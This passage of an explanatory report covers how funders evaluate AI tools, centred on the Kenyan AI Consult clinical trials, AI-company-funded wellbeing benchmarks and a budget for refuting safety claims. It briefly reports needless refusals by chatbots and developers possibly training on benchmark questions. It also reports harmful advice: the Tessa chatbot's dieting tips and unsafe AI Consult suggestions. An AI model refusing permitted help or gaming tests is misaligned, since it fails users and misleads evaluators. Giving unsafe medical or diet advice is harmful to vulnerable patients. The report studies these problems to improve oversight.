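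Teams are free to publish negative results, and the funders expect them to. A team whose tool fails has still done what the grant paid for. Wellcome's *EVAH* promises free online access to all findings, and grantees must let other researchers combine their results with those of other studies. The call is weaker on independence. Each team must include a partner responsible for the evaluation, but the call, unlike the i3 education grants, does not bar the tool's developer from taking that role.

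The organisers expected to tell applicants in June 2026 whether a funder was taking their proposal forward. Each funder then had to complete its own checks before making an award.

### Four levels of evaluation

A funder also has to decide what kind of test to ask for, and when. The Agency Fund, a charitable fund, developed a four-level framework for this. The Center for Global Development then brought together 30 experts, including staff of the Agency Fund and the research organisation IDinsight, to turn it into a guide. A summary of the guide, the Center's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), sets out the minimum an organisation should do at each level.

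AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Nairobi, is a good example because it has been through all four. It belongs to Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics with more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer has to read a red warning before going on, but can then ignore it.

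*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development and a first large study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomised trial.

| Level | Minimum test | What happened with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the AI perform as intended? | Experts check its answers to 30–50 varied cases, with a pass mark and a safety measure | Penda's staff reviewed 100 real cases |
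| 2. Do people use the product? | Record first use and repeated use, then test improvements | Clinicians used the first version in about 60% of visits |
| 3. Does it change what users think or do? | Measure a relevant behaviour and an early sign of harm | Doctors looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits |
| 4. Does it improve people's lives? | Compare users with a suitable group, keep versions under control and record costs | A trial followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days |

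At level 1, Penda's reviewers scored the tool's advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge one other case. Finding no harmful advice in 99 cases is encouraging but does not show that harmful advice is rare. If 3 per cent of the tool's advice were harmful, a sample of 99 cases would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. Penda also ran this audit after clinicians had begun using the tool, whereas under the playbook a product should pass before deployment.

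The weakness at level 2 was more obvious. The first version gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button, and they often ignored the advice even when it was correct. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Penda also shadowed clinicians and found that replies were arriving too late to be useful, so it cut the average wait to under three seconds. It tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, that figure was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings than among those who couldn't. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers.

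### Why a trial can come too early

Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, advise funders not to demand a study of a product's effects on health or income until it has passed the earlier levels, which test its answers and usage. A chatbot is unlikely to improve anyone's health if it is unreliable or nobody uses it. The earlier tests are also cheap and quick to repeat after each change, whereas a trial is expensive and works best when the product stays the same.

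The first version of AI Consult shows how an early trial could waste money. Suppose the tool helps only in visits where clinicians use it. At 60 per cent use, the average benefit across all visits is 60 per cent of what full use would give. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so the trial would need 1 ÷ 0.6², or about 2.8, times as many patients. A smaller trial would probably find no effect, and the funder might drop the tool even though its main fault was that its button was inconvenient to use.

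The drawback is that a developer can keep improving its usage figures and never reach a trial. People may use a product heavily without benefiting, and Abrol and colleagues acknowledge that relying too much on an AI tutor can harm learning. A funder could prevent endless delay by agreeing at the start what results would trigger a trial and who would run it. The early levels also need repeating after an upgrade. Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, gave its dieting advice after its supplier changed how the chatbot composed replies.

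An early trial can also show that a tool helps. During a pilot, the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo ran a randomised study of Letrus, which uses AI to give students feedback on their essays. Students who used it wrote more and scored higher on national writing tests. They also had more individual contact with their teachers, who spent less time on routine marking. The state then extended Letrus to all its schools.

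### What the Kenyan studies found

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. Outside doctors then read a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without the tool, the doctors found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

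The difference was smaller in patients' own reports. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Penda had these reports for fewer than four in ten patients.

Agweyu and colleagues began their trial four days after that study ended. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

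| | OpenAI-funded study | Gates-funded trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no significant difference |
| Quality of care on paper | Better with AI | Better with AI |
| Harm traced to the tool | None found | None found |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower. The adjustment matters because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, including one where clinicians with the tool treated 1,088 of the 1,489 patients. Even the adjusted difference could easily be due to chance, as the likely range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

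The tool may still be useful. The middle estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the AI cost about four cents a patient. If that estimate is right, each failure avoided costs about $8 in model fees. The full cost would be higher because someone also has to maintain the tool and train the staff, but clinicians using AI prescribed slightly cheaper antibiotics, which saved about 15 cents a patient.

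The tool may also have benefits that do not appear within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a Penda clinician who credits it with catching an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. One case is weak evidence, but a child sent home with such a defect might seem well two weeks later. Penda's care was also unusually well organised before it introduced AI, which left less room for improvement. Simple automated reminders, along with other quality work, had already raised its compliance with national guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. Other clinics could try those reminders before buying AI.

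The trial's safety findings are reassuring only about common harms. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 that were clearly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, which gives some protection against bad advice but also wastes good advice. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. None of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths in the trial was linked to the tool. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

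### How much the funder's identity mattered

OpenAI paid for the first study, supplied the model, chose the doctors who rated the records and helped to analyse the results, so it had an obvious interest in a good result. The raters were not told which clinicians had used AI, which was a strong protection against bias. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that a trial paid for by the Gates Foundation also found better records, diagnoses and treatment plans. OpenAI's money does not seem to have produced a false finding about the quality of care shown in the records.

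The larger difference was in emphasis. The summary of the OpenAI-funded study includes the fall in errors and the clinicians' praise for the tool, but the patients' answers appear only in the body of the paper. The main outcome of the Gates-funded trial was patients' health, and its published result was null. The Gates Foundation also backs Evidence for AI in Health, so the publication of that null result is a good sign for teams worried about reporting a failure there. The trial was not wholly independent either, since several of its authors work for Penda.

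Neither study tested AI against extra human help. In the OpenAI-funded study, the AI group also got coaching and feedback on how they used the tool, which may explain part of the improvement. A third group with the same coaching but no AI would have helped to separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of the AI.

### When AI companies pay for benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions that lets people compare AI models. In 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million to outside researchers for benchmarks of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing, including how they respond to someone in a mental health crisis. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for diet advice after revealing a history of disordered eating. The reply may look harmless on its own, so researchers have to test the whole conversation.

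The terms protect publication well. Researchers must release their tests for anyone to use. *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto or delay the findings and that researchers must disclose who funded them. Grants are typically between $500,000 and $1.5 million, so the $5 million is enough for three to ten teams. Anthropic planned to invite full proposals by 5 October.

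Anthropic still chooses the teams and decides what a good test looks like. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, it asks researchers to check scores against human experts, to use at least 100 test items for complex conversations or 1,000 for simple ones, and to count both harmful replies and needless refusals. Counting both is sensible, because a chatbot that refuses to talk when someone mentions despair can also do harm. But a company that sells a chatbot also has a commercial reason to dislike refusals, and a clinician might weigh the two failures differently.

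Anthropic's guidance also warns against letting a model grade itself or a closely related model. In the Kenyan study, which tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, human doctors' ratings of the records indicated that the tool had cut treatment errors by 13 per cent, while ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 indicated a cut of 22 per cent. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the doctors missed, but a funder should not rely on its ratings alone.

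Competition for grants also threatens independence. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* reports more than 1,000 applications for a similar programme worth up to $2 million. A panel of internal researchers and experts reviewed the applications, according to OpenAI's *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025). A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if the company never asks to see a draft. Companies could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting an outside panel choose the projects.

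Developers could also train on the questions in a published benchmark, unless researchers keep some of them secret. A low score has consequences only if someone acts on it, and Anthropic's announcement does not commit the company to fix or withhold a model that scores badly.

### A budget for refuting safety claims

Researchers are seldom paid to show that someone else's safety claim is wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that funders reserve 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for this. Teams would compete for grants by submitting a credible plan to test a prominent claim. A shared budget suits this work because a single laboratory gains little by paying to check a rival's claims.

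Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of alignment papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie was the only person who judged the papers. Nobody has tried the proposed budget in AI safety research, though similar arrangements have paid for replications in psychology and economics. The range of 5 to 10 per cent is a suggestion, not a calculated figure.

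The same share of funding would pay for much more checking at some funders than at others. At Anthropic's programme it would come to $250,000 to $500,000, or at most one grant of the usual size. At Evidence for AI in Health it would come to $3 million to $6 million, enough for one or two of its largest studies. Small funders would have to pool their money to check anything expensive.

If a foundation awards the grant for a good plan, before anyone knows the result, a team does not have to find a fault to get paid. The team might still look harder for faults than for confirmation, since refuting a famous claim makes a better paper than confirming it. Publishing the plan in advance would limit this. Navaie also suggests using a lottery to choose some of the claims to check, so that a laboratory cannot avoid checks on its strongest claims by presenting them as less important.

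Checkers would also need access to the model, which its developer may refuse. Navaie proposes letting approved outsiders examine confidential material, such as prompts, test records or the model itself, without publishing it. A funder has the most power to insist on that access when it awards the original research grant, before there is any claim to refute.
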